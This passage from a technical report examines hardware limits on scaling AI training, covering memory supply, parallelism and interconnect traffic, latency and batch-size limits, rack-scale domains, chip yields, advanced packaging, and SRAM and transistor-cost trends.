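A glut could still help AI developers. If manufacturers finish their factories just as demand slows, HBM will be cheap for those still buying, and designers could afford more of it per accelerator. A shortage that lasts until 2030, as SK Hynix expects, would do more harm to scaling. AI companies could keep buying by outbidding makers of phones and PCs, but memory would take up more of each year's budget. Reinforcement learning and long-running agents, which depend most on memory, would become more expensive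 than one would estimate from FLOP/s alone.

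## Can the links between chips keep a larger cluster busy?

Slow memory makes a chip wait for its own data. In a cluster, chips also wait for each other, because they have to exchange results at every training step. Adding chips reduces the arithmetic each one does per step, but the exchanges don't shrink as fast. Beyond some cluster size, the chips spend more time communicating than calculating.

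### Four ways to divide the work

Developers can split a training step in four ways. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) compares the traffic each one causes. Activations are the numbers that pass from one layer to the next.

| Method | What each chip or group of chips holds | What it sends | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and a share of the batch | Gradients for all the weights | Once per step |
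| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each weight matrix | Partial results for the other slices to add up | Several times per layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few consecutive layers | Activations | At each boundary between groups |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in each layer | Activations of tokens whose next expert is elsewhere | At most layers |

Tensor parallelism usually causes the most traffic, so developers keep it among chips with the fastest links. Pipeline parallelism causes little, but it can leave chips idle. If a whole batch moves through eight groups in one piece, only one group works at a time. Cutting the batch into smaller pieces lets the groups work on different pieces at once:

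idle share = (groups − 1) / (groups − 1 + pieces)

With 8 groups and 32 pieces, each chip is idle for 7/39, or 18%, of the time. A newer schedule removes this idle time by using it to compute weight gradients. In the backward pass, earlier layers need the activation gradients straight away, but no other group needs the weight gradients until the end of the step, so a chip can put off computing them until it would otherwise be idle.

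Large training runs combine these methods. If network traffic were the only concern, the best way to use 16 times as many chips would be to double the copies of the model, double the pipeline groups and cut each matrix into four times as many slices (2 × 2 × 4 = 16).

Every cut also lowers arithmetic intensity. Halving all three dimensions of a matrix multiplication reduces the arithmetic eightfold but the data only fourfold, so each chip moves twice as many bytes per FLOP.

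### Why gradients cost two words per parameter

In data parallelism, every copy of the model computes gradients from its own share of the batch, and all the copies need the sum. This operation is called an all-reduce. Suppose four chips each hold a full copy. The software divides the list of gradients into quarters and assigns one to each chip:

1. Each chip receives the other three chips' versions of its quarter and adds them up. It has now received three quarters of a word per parameter, where a word is one number.
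2. Each chip receives the three finished quarters from the others, which is another three quarters of a word per parameter.

With four chips, each chip receives a total of 1.5 words per parameter. With N chips, each receives 2(N − 1)/N, which is 1.75 for eight chips and 1.998 for a thousand, so the total stays below two however large the cluster is. Switches that do the addition inside the network can roughly halve the total.

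The time each chip spends exchanging data stays constant as the cluster grows, but its share of the arithmetic shrinks. For example, a model might have 4 billion parameters and train on batches of 4 million tokens, using H100s that each receive 50 GB a second from other servers. Each chip receives two 16-bit numbers per parameter, or 16 GB, which takes 0.32 seconds. The arithmetic for a batch would take one H100 96 seconds at its peak speed, so 300 chips would finish it in 0.32 seconds, the same time as the exchange. With 3,000 chips, the arithmetic would take 0.03 seconds, while the exchange would still take 0.32.

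A larger model doesn't change the 300, because arithmetic and traffic both grow in proportion to the parameters, but a larger batch changes it by adding arithmetic without adding gradients.

### How large a run can current links support?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large training runs could get before data movement wasted much of the hardware. They replaced a real model with a stack of blocks, each containing two matrix multiplications. Then they wrote a program that searches the ways of splitting a run across chips and picks the fastest.

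The baseline is a three-month run on servers of eight GPUs. NVLink, Nvidia's fastest connection, joins the GPUs inside a server, and a slower network called InfiniBand joins the servers. The model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, the rule of thumb from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study. The assumptions that no chip ever fails and that tokens spread evenly over the experts are generous.

They defined the limit as the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

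| GPU | Dense models (FLOP) | Mixture-of-experts models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 (2020) | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 (2022) | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |

The H100 reaches the limit earlier than the older A100. A server of H100s does about 3.2 times as much arithmetic as a server of A100s, but its links to other servers are only twice as fast.

Reaching 10²⁸ FLOP in three months would take about 3 million H100s running at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. Beyond the limit, a developer can still train faster by adding chips, but each chip contributes less.

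Improving the H100 cluster moves the limit for dense models:

| Change | Utilisation falls beyond (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ |

Either change alone helps 5- or 20-fold, while both together help 2,500-fold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think the combined case may be unrealistic, and conclude that better links would help at most 100-fold.

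### The latency wall

Bandwidth can grow with the number of chips and cables, but some steps in training have to happen one after another. A layer can't start until the previous one has finished, and a batch can't start until the previous one has updated the weights. Each step has a minimum duration, or latency, even when it involves almost no data.

The shortest possible run follows from counting these steps:

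1. Each block needs two multiplications in the forward pass, and two more in the backward pass that the next block has to wait for. With L blocks, a training step takes at least 4 × L × t, where t is the latency of one multiplication and the communication that goes with it.
2. A model with N parameters trains on 20 × N tokens. At b tokens per batch, that takes 20 × N / b steps.
3. Multiplying the two gives the lower bound on the run time:

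run time ≥ 80 × N × L × t / b

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set t at 9 microseconds. About half of that is the shortest time they measured for a matrix multiplication on an A100, and the rest allows for network latency. For a model with a trillion parameters, 100 blocks and batches of 4 million tokens, each step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. The run has 5 million steps, so it takes at least 18,000 seconds, or five hours. Real runs of this size, about 10²⁶ FLOP, last weeks or months, so latency hardly affects them.

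Three months is 430 times as long as five hours, so the largest model that could finish training in that time has about 430 trillion parameters. If N is the number of parameters, training compute is 6 × N × 20 × N, or 120 × N², which gives about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Adding more chips would not let a three-month run exceed this limit, which is called the latency wall.

Chips would sit idle much of the time in such a run. Keeping them busy requires about 2 × L pieces in the pipeline. Each chip does six multiplications per piece, so a step then lasts at least 12 × L × t instead of 4 × L × t. With steps three times as long, the model can be only a third as large, and the run can use only a ninth of the compute, or about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

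Because compute grows with N², doubling the batch, halving the number of layers or halving the latency each raises the wall fourfold. Latency has limited room to fall, since a tenth of its present value would be only several times the delay of reading from a chip's own memory. Making models wider and shallower might help more, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much that would reduce performance.

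In its 2024 report, Epoch AI placed the wall between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. This estimate isn't independent confirmation, because Erdil worked at Epoch AI. Developers would probably be unable to afford a run that large anyway. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

### How fast can batches grow?

Batch size has the most room to change. A batch gives a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to adjust the weights, and a larger batch gives a less noisy one. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed a formula for the progress made in one step:

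progress = maximum progress / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

A training step makes 20% of the maximum possible progress at a quarter of the critical batch size, 50% at the critical size, and 80% at four times the critical size. The first fourfold increase in batch size therefore multiplies progress per step by 2.5, and the second by only 1.6.

The critical batch size rises as a model improves, because more examples are needed to reveal a good model's remaining errors. In the baseline of *Data Movement Limits*, it grows as compute^(1/6). DeepSeek reported growth of about compute^0.33 in 2024, although many of its models trained on more data than the Chinchilla rule suggests. Starting from 4 million tokens at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the baseline gives a batch of about 24 million tokens at 10²⁸ FLOP, and DeepSeek's exponent gives about 126 million. DeepSeek's exponent also raises the simulated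 limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, far more than any hardware improvement did.

Later research mostly favours faster growth than the baseline. *Power Lines* (2025) found that the critical batch size follows a power law in the number of training tokens, and cites an earlier fit of 22.91 × tokens^0.47 for a model with 302 million parameters. Under the Chinchilla rule, tokens grow with the square root of compute, so the critical batch size in this fit grows as about compute^0.23. That exponent lies between the other two, but the curve starts higher. At 10²⁸ FLOP it gives about 116 million tokens, close to the DeepSeek figure, though this extrapolates very far beyond the small model used for the fit.

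Model size seems to matter much less. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reports that the number of steps needed to reach a given loss at a given batch size hardly changes with model size, but does change with the amount of data. The number of steps grows more slowly than the data. With an exponent of 0.47, a hundred times as many tokens require about 11 times as many steps.

Better training methods may allow even larger batches. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a small model trained on 10.4 billion tokens reached losses within 0.004 of each other at every batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The fit cited in *Power Lines* would put the critical batch size at about 1.2 million tokens. The two studies define "critical" differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

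Developers can also enlarge the batch during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the critical batch size during training and found that it increases. A run can therefore start with small batches and switch to larger ones later, which saves steps without wasting data early on.

### Has the first limit arrived?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote in late 2024 that training would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years if it kept growing 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, the largest runs should have reached almost 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP two years later. David Sacks's figure for leading models is roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a little below that trend, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at least ten times less compute.

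Growth at the old rate from 10²⁷ FLOP would reach the limit of 1–2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the second half of 2028. The forecast date therefore looks slightly early, but nobody outside the laboratories yet knows whether utilisation falls at that scale. Hardware changes since the forecast should also raise the limit.

### From eight chips to a rack

A scale-up domain is a group of accelerators joined by the fastest links, so that they work almost as one machine. With H100s, it usually contained eight GPUs. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 in one rack, and each GPU can send 900 GB a second while receiving as much, according to SemiAnalysis. Rubin, which Nvidia put into full production in 2026, keeps the 72-GPU rack. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, list rack-scale systems from rivals Amazon and AMD, and note that Google's TPUs worked at that scale before the GB200 did.

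The effect on training can be large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's bandwidth limit treats each domain as one big chip, and for a domain of n chips it simplifies to:

largest efficient run ∝ (n × links² × memory / arithmetic²)²

The last three terms are speeds per chip, and "links" means the links between domains. Increasing a domain from 8 to 72 chips of the same type raises the limit 81-fold, which would take the H100's limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. But doubling each chip's arithmetic speed and leaving the rest unchanged cuts the limit 16-fold.

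A GB200 has about 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of an H100 and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. If the links between racks were no faster than those between H100 servers, the formula would give a limit of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is ten times the H100's limit and the size of run that Epoch AI projected for 2030. The estimate is rough because the formula is accurate only to within an order of magnitude or two, but it suggests that larger domains have postponed the first limit by a year or more.

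### Copper's short reach

Nvidia uses copper wires inside its racks because they are cheap and need no equipment to convert electrical signals into light. But signals weaken as they travel through copper, and faster signals weaken more, so the chips have to sit closer together as link speeds rise.

Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, expect domains of more than 144 GPUs to need optical links, because a rack that size already packs in about as many chips as copper can reach. They also report that Nvidia hasn't managed another doubling of the signal speed on each wire, from 224 to 448 gigabits a second. In March 2026 they expected this roadmap:

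| Design | GPUs | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Copper |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 (the Kyber rack) | 144 | Copper |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 576 in 8 racks | Copper in each rack, optical between racks |
| Feynman NVL1152 | 1,152 in 8 racks | Probably the same |

Nvidia's rack names can mislead because the company has sometimes counted each piece of silicon inside a package as a separate GPU. It once planned to call the 72-package Rubin rack NVL144 too.

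Optical links reach much further but have been too expensive for this purpose. Patel and colleagues judged an earlier concept for joining 576 GB200s uneconomic because its plug-in optical modules added so much to the cost. Co-packaged optics shorten the electrical path by putting the converters between electrical and optical signals beside the switch chip. Patel and colleagues expected NVL576 only in test quantities and large-scale production to start in the Feynman generation.

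Kyber shows how hard it has become to connect more GPUs with copper. Its GPUs connect through a large circuit board instead of more than 20,000 separate cables. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) describes a board of nearly a square metre, with 78 layers and wires no more than 25 micrometres apart. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that problems with this board had delayed Kyber by more than a year, to 2028. It also reported that Nvidia had planned to join two 72-GPU racks as a stopgap, but dropped the plan after its largest customers objected to running them as one unit.

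Nvidia has not confirmed the delay. It told Tom's Hardware, "Our roadmap is intact," but didn't say whether it meant the original dates. A week later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had not addressed the Kyber reports (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Suppliers in Taiwan expected little effect on Nvidia's chip roadmap, according to Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack*.

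If SemiAnalysis is right, the largest copper domain will stay at 72 GPUs through 2027, after growing ninefold in one generation. By the formula above, doubling the domain to 144 GPUs would raise the bandwidth limit on training fourfold. The largest known training runs are far below that limit, so a year's delay would have little effect on training.

### How large a model can a rack serve?

Users would notice the size of the domain sooner. To generate a token, the chips have to read the model's weights, and chips within a domain all read their shares at once. A model that doesn't fit in one domain can run across several, but each token then has to pass through them one after another, so the user waits longer.

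Suppose each user should get 80 tokens a second and speculative decoding yields three tokens per pass. Each pass can then take up to 37.5 milliseconds (ms). Weights stored in 4 bits fill half the memory and KV caches fill the other half. A GB200 has 192 GB of memory and reads 8 TB a second, so it reads its 96 GB of weights in 12 ms. Reading the caches adds another 12 ms in total, however many racks are in the row, because each rack reads only the caches of the requests passing through it. After the caches are read, 25.5 ms remain, enough to read the weights of two racks.

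| Scale-up domain | Memory | Time to read all of it | Domains in a row | Largest model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 0.64 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| 72 GB200s | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 28 trillion |
| 72 Rubins | 21 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |

These are rough upper estimates that ignore the time for communication and arithmetic. The gain from the first row to the second comes entirely from larger domains with more memory. Most of the gain from the second row to the third comes from faster HBM, which lets a token pass through four racks in the time it previously took to pass through two.

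For comparison, a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP might have about 10 trillion parameters, if it uses an eighth of them for each token and trains on 120 tokens per parameter used. Its weights would fit in one GB200 rack. They would fill 16 servers of eight H100s each, and a user would get at most 15 tokens a second from those servers. Under these assumptions, small domains made such models impractical to serve in the H100 era, but now the compute available for training limits their size more than the rack does.

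### Training across several sites

A developer who can't get enough power in one place may want to train one model at several sites. Epoch AI thinks Google probably did this with Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023.

Long distances between sites rule out most ways of splitting the work. Light takes about 5 ms to travel 1,000 km through optical fibre. If sites that far apart used tensor parallelism to split every layer of a 100-block model between them, each training step would include at least 400 such trips in sequence, which would take at least 2 seconds. With data parallelism, each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the batch, and the sites then combine their gradients. This requires only one all-reduce per step, so the delay is about 10 ms.

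The gradients themselves are the larger burden. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would train about 41 trillion parameters on 820 trillion tokens. With the baseline's batch of 39 million tokens, that takes 21 million steps, or one every 0.9 seconds over 216 days. Each site would have to receive two 16-bit words per parameter at every step, or about 1.5 petabits (1.5 × 10¹⁵ bits) a second. With only two sites, the all-reduce needs one word per parameter, which halves the rate.

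Epoch AI expected links between data centres to reach 4 to 20 petabits a second if existing trends continued, which it calculated would support training runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. It concluded that bandwidth would be a smaller obstacle than power. Larger batches would further reduce the bandwidth needed, because the sites would exchange gradients less often. With the fit cited in *Power Lines*, the batch would be six times larger, and the requirement would fall from 1.5 petabits a second to about 0.25.

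Reinforcement learning needs much less bandwidth between sites if some sites only generate attempts at tasks, because those sites send back text and occasionally receive new weights. A 10-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter is 5 TB, which a link of one terabit per second can deliver in 40 seconds.

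## What do smaller transistors, chip yield and packaging still contribute?

The more work each accelerator can do, the fewer accelerators and links between them a given job needs. Smaller transistors explain little of the recent gains in AI chips. Designers now also put much more silicon into each accelerator, and the amount they can afford to use depends on manufacturing defects.

### Why defects limit the size of a chip

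A factory builds chips in layers on a wafer, usually 30 cm across. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film. A machine projects the layer's pattern onto a small area, then moves the wafer and repeats until the pattern covers it. Chemicals then carve the pattern into the material below. The most advanced chips can need 1,000 or more manufacturing steps (LaPedus, 2025, *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*). Finally, a saw cuts the wafer into separate pieces called dies.

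A speck of dust or a badly printed wire can ruin a die. Yield is the share of dies that work, and if defects land at random it follows a simple formula:

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

The product in brackets is the average number of defects per die. If the process leaves 0.1 defects per cm², a die of 8 cm², about the size of an H100, has 0.8 defects on average. Since exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, about 45% of the dies have no defects.

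| Die area | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.2 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 90% | 82% |
| 2 cm² | 82% | 67% |
| 4 cm² | 67% | 45% |
| 8 cm² | 45% | 20% |

Real defects tend to cluster, which spares more dies than the formula predicts, but large dies still suffer most.

A new process starts with many defects, and engineers gradually remove their causes. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, tests each process on a block of memory. For its 2 nm process (a marketing name that doesn't match any length on the chip), the average yield of a 256-megabit test memory rose from about 35% in April 2023 to 70% in March 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*. *IEDM 2025* (Jones, 2025) reports an average above 80%, citing the paper TSMC presented in December 2024. By the formula, a yield of 35% means 1.05 defects per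 test memory and 80% means 0.22, so defects fell almost fivefold in 20 months.

Those yields don't apply to accelerators. At 2 nm, 256 megabits fit in about 7 mm², less than a hundredth of the area of an H100. TSMC doesn't publish the yields of its customers' products, and rumours about yield are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the die. With one defect per cm², 37% of 1 cm² dies would work, but only one in 3,000 dies of 8 cm² would. Jones makes a similar point about a report that Intel's competing 18A process had a yield of only 10%. Two of his sources also told him the report was untrue.

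### Switching off faulty units and joining smaller dies

A GPU contains many copies of the same processing unit. The H100's design has 144, but Nvidia sells the chip with 132 switched on, so a die can have up to 12 faulty units and still be usable. Suppose the units cover 80% of an 8 cm² die. A defect then ruins the die only if it lands in the other 1.6 cm², so leaving 8% of the units off raises the yield from 45% to about 85%.

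Cerebras takes this approach to its extreme by selling a single chip of about 460 cm², cut from a whole wafer. At 0.1 defects per cm², it would average 46 defects, so practically none would be free of them. The chip still works because its wiring routes data around the faulty units.

Designers can also build a large chip from smaller dies. An 8 cm² die has a yield of 45%, compared with 67% for a 4 cm² die. Testing the small dies first and joining only the good ones produces more working chips per wafer. Ignoring waste at the edges, a wafer has room for 88 large dies, of which about 40 work, or 176 small ones, of which about 118 work, enough for 59 pairs. Joining untested dies would gain nothing, because both dies in a pair would work only 45% of the time (0.67 × 0.67).

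### Chips larger than one exposure

The machines that print chips can expose at most 26 × 33 mm (8.6 cm²) at a time. The H100 die covers 8.1 cm², so Nvidia could not have made it much larger even with a perfect yield. The newest machines print finer details but expose only half that area.

Advanced packaging gets around this limit by joining several dies. In its version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), TSMC places tested dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring. It then mounts the interposer on a substrate, a small stiff board that widens the spacing of the connections to match a server's circuit board. The interposer's wiring is much coarser than a processor's, so TSMC can print it in several adjoining exposures, or use small silicon bridges only where two dies meet.

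Packaging engineers measure package size in reticles, a unit named after the plate that carries the pattern for one exposure. TSMC began mass-producing 5.5-reticle packages (about 47 cm²) in 2026. By 2028 it plans to make 14-reticle packages (about 120 cm²) with roughly 10 processor dies and 20 HBM stacks, according to Focus Taiwan. Nvidia's Blackwell has two processor dies and eight HBM stacks.

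Putting more dies in one package lets them exchange data over very short wires, which saves energy and eases the communication limits on large training runs. It doesn't save silicon, since ten dies use as much factory capacity in one package as they do in separate packages. In the identity for training compute, larger packages raise the peak speed of each chip but reduce the number of chips that can be supplied.

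### How yields multiply

A device made of many parts works only if all of them do, so its yield is the product of the yields of its parts. If each layer of an HBM stack has a 99% chance of being sound and properly attached, a stack of 12 layers has a yield of 0.99¹², or about 89%. With 16 layers, the yield falls to about 85%. To get back to 89%, the manufacturer would have to raise the yield of each layer to 99.25% by eliminating a quarter of the faults.

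Packages follow the same rule. Jun He, who runs advanced packaging at TSMC, said in August 2026 that yields of the 5.5-reticle packages were consistently above 98% and reached 99% for some products, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). These yields presumably cover only the packaging step, which starts with dies that have passed their tests.

For a package with ten parts, like Blackwell, a 98% yield means that each part is attached successfully 99.8% of the time. At the same success rate, a package with 30 parts would yield 94%. The failure rate would nearly triple, and each failure could waste three times as many good parts. Jun He has said that TSMC needs yields above 90% to avoid losing money, according to a news report reposted on SemiWiki. In August, he said that in packages larger than three reticles, every component has to meet car-industry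 quality standards to keep failures acceptable (Wallstreetcn's *TSMC's "Mr. CoWoS": ABF Substrate Shortage May Be Second Only to Memory* (2026)).

Large packages also warp. Soldering heats the package by more than 200°C, and an ordinary substrate expands several times as much as silicon. If silicon expands by 3 parts per million per degree and the substrate by 15, then heating a package 7 cm wide by 220°C makes the substrate expand about 0.18 mm more than the silicon. The package bends, and connections at the edges can crack or fail to form. For layers of the same thickness and materials, the bend grows with the square of the width. A 14-reticle package would bend about 2.5 times as much as a 5.5-reticle one, unless engineers make the substrate stiffer or choose materials that expand less.

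### Packaging capacity and scarce materials in 2026

TSMC doubled its CoWoS packaging capacity three years running, according to Jun He. TrendForce estimates that this capacity could reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026, and that packaging contractors could add another 50,000 to 60,000. TrendForce put the industry's shortfall at around 20% and expected it to narrow to about 10% by the end of the year.

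Statements from TSMC and its suppliers differ on how close supply is to demand. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS packaging capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Jun He described supply in August as "very close" to demand. In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that packaging and TSMC's two newest processes were still in short supply. In October, Tom's Hardware reported in *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by 20%, which TSMC has not confirmed. If TSMC is considering such a large increase, it probably doesn't expect the shortage to end soon.

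Growth in packaging capacity is also slowing. TrendForce expects TSMC to add more than 60% in 2027. TSMC projects growth of more than 80% a year through 2027 for CoWoS and its die-stacking technology together, according to Design & Reuse's *TSMC Highlights 2nm and Advanced Packaging Progress* (2026). Epoch AI measured 3.3-fold yearly growth in the world's AI computing capacity. If packaging capacity doubled each year, the computing power per packaging wafer must have grown about 1.65-fold a year. If that gain continues, packaging growth of 60–80% would support growth in computing capacity of about 2.6- to 3-fold a year. That is slower than in recent years but faster than the 2.3-fold that Epoch AI projected in 2024.

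The supply of materials may not keep up even with the slower pace. Substrates contain layers of an insulating film called ABF, and the Japanese company Ajinomoto holds more than 95% of the market for it (James (2026), in *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*). Jun He expects that only memory will be in shorter supply than ABF substrates in the coming years. Nvidia, AMD and large cloud companies have reserved capacity through 2028 and want suppliers to plan expansions for 2029 and 2030 (Wang (2026), in *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills*).

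Another scarce material is T-glass, a glass cloth that barely expands when heated, which helps keep packages flat. Li (2026), in *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*, reports that its maker, Nittobo, plans to reach 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 capacity by fiscal 2029. That is about 38% growth a year, roughly half the rate TSMC projects for packaging. Wang (2026), in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*, reports that the shortage of such cloth should last through 2027. Nittobo's latest addition to the plan costs about $127 million, little more than 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. AI companies could easily pay for more T-glass capacity, but a supplier has to build it and has to believe that demand will last.

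### Why SRAM stopped shrinking

Packaging matters more now partly because shrinking transistors no longer helps every part of a chip. The clearest case is SRAM, the built-in memory where an accelerator keeps the numbers it is working on so that it doesn't have to fetch them repeatedly from HBM.

An SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. Four hold the bit, and two connect it to the wires that read and write it. The connecting transistors must be weak enough not to disturb the bit during a read but strong enough to overwrite it during a write. Random differences between very small transistors upset this balance, as an engineer at Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher*.

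TSMC advertised its 3 nm generation as having 1.6 to 1.7 times the density of 5 nm for logic, the circuits that calculate, and originally promised 1.2 times the density for SRAM. But WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) showed that the SRAM cell shrank only from 0.021 to 0.0199 µm² in the first version of the process, and not at all in N3E, the more widely used version. Patel and Ahmad (2022) explain in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* that TSMC gave up the smaller cell to improve yields.

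Patel and Ahmad describe a typical chip as half logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits, which handle signals such as those to other chips. With density gains of 1.7 for logic, none for SRAM and 1.1 for analog, the new area is:

0.5/1.7 + 0.3/1 + 0.2/1.1 = 0.78 of the old area

The whole chip is therefore only about 1.3 times as dense, although the headline figure for logic is accurate. SRAM also takes up a larger share of the chip as logic shrinks. In WikiChip Fuse's example, that share rises from 17.6% at 16 nm to 22.5% at 5 nm and nearly 30% at 3 nm.

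SRAM scaling had visibly slowed one generation before it stalled. An engineer at Cadence, another maker of design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that SRAM density had typically risen by 50–100% per generation. TSMC's step from 7 to 5 nm increased it by only 29%, as the cell shrank from 0.027 to 0.021 µm², according to the cell sizes in Jones and WikiChip Fuse. This slowdown did not show up in logic density.

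### Did the SRAM cell shrink again at 2 nm?

Published figures for the size of a memory cell in TSMC's 2 nm process conflict. Tom's Hardware reported 0.0175 µm², citing a paper that TSMC had yet to present, but Jones reviewed the paper and found that it gave no cell size. TSMC published one in a second paper in February 2025. The abstract, on TSMC's *Memory* page, gives a cell of 0.021 µm², which had not shrunk since the 5 nm process, and an array density of 38.1 megabits per mm², 1.1 times that of the previous generation.

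The smaller figure was probably a miscalculation. Array density appeared to have risen 1.2-fold, from 31.8 to 38 megabits per mm², and dividing 0.021 µm² by 1.2 gives 0.0175 µm². This assumes that cells fill the same share of the array in both generations. Jones warns that they don't, because an array also contains circuits for reading and writing. The share that cells fill (array density multiplied by cell size) was 68% at 7 nm and is 80% at 2 nm.

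TSMC raised that share by connecting more cells to each set of read and write circuits. The cells in a column share a wire, and when the chip reads one cell, the others leak a little current onto that wire. With too many cells, the leakage hides the signal. The new transistors leak less relative to the current they carry when switched on, so TSMC could raise the limit from 256 to 512 cells per wire, according to LaPedus.

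This recovery is partial and has a limit. If cells of 0.021 µm² filled the entire array, its density would be 47.6 megabits per mm², only 1.25 times the present figure. Further progress needs a smaller cell, which the Synopsys engineers expect in later versions of the technology. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) reports that Intel has reached the same cell size and array density with its 18A process.

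The fastest type of cell has shrunk less. Between 5 and 2 nm, logic area fell by 40% but the area of the six-transistor high-current cell fell by only 2%, according to figures from the chip designer MediaTek reported in *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026).

Using much more SRAM in accelerators can't solve the problem. Even a die as large as the exposure area, filled entirely with TSMC's densest 2 nm SRAM, would hold only about 4 GB, a twentieth of the HBM on an H100. Designers can put SRAM on a separate die, made with an older and cheaper process, and stack it on the processor. AMD already stacks memory on some of its processors, but Semiconductor Engineering's sources consider the method too expensive for all but premium chips.

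### What a shrink still buys, and what it costs

According to TSMC's *Logic* page, moving from 3 to 2 nm gives more than 1.15 times the density and either 15% more speed or 30% less power. LaPedus says new processes now arrive every two to three years, so density is growing by only about 5–7% a year. The power saving is more useful to AI developers. Using 30% less power for the same work means 1.43 times as much arithmetic per watt, a gain of 13–20% a year. If accelerators got the full saving, that would be half to three-quarters of the 28% yearly improvement in efficiency that Epoch AI measured.

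However, shrinking transistors no longer makes them much cheaper. Patel and Ahmad estimated that a 3 nm wafer cost about 35% more than a 5 nm one. In the best case, transistor density rose by 56%, so a buyer got about 15% more transistors for the same money, the weakest improvement from any major process in more than 50 years. For a typical chip, density rose by 30%, so the cost per transistor increased by about 4%.

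The cost per transistor may rise further at 2 nm. Jones puts the price of a 3 nm wafer below $20,000. A 2 nm wafer holds 1.15 times as many transistors, so each transistor would cost more if the wafer cost more than $23,000. At the widely reported price of $30,000, each would cost at least 30% more, though Jones thinks large customers will pay less for the wafers.

The cost of transistors, whose decline drove computing for half a century, has therefore almost stopped falling. This affects AI companies less than phone makers, because processors account for only about 13% of what accelerator designers spend on components. A 30% rise in the cost of processors would add about 4% to that spending, far less than recent increases in memory prices.

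### Few suppliers at every step

TSMC is for now effectively the only company making 3 nm chips for outside customers, according to I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*. TSMC also makes most advanced packages, and Chen reports that Nvidia and Apple take most of its newest capacity. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest chip layers.

Competitors are closest to catching up in packaging. Intel's EMIB-T joins dies with small silicon bridges inside the substrate. SemiAnalysis considers it the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large accelerators and expects Google to use it for a future TPU. But EMIB-T packages need substrates too, so switching to Intel wouldn't remove the dependence on Ajinomoto's film.

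Politics can interrupt such a supply chain even when the technology and factories work well. In August 2026, Ajinomoto reportedly told customers in mainland China that it would cut their ABF supply by 30%, after Beijing restricted rare earth exports. Chinese producers meet less than 5% of the country's demand for ABF. American chip designers depend just as heavily on TSMC and can't switch manufacturers quickly, because they settle most designs one to three years in advance.

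## Can enough power reach the chips and the site?

Putting more silicon into each package also concentrates heat and electric current in a small space. Chips do more arithmetic per watt every year, but training compute has grown much faster than efficiency. Developers therefore need more electricity each year and have to deliver it to denser racks and larger sites.

### Efficiency grows too slowly to hold power steady

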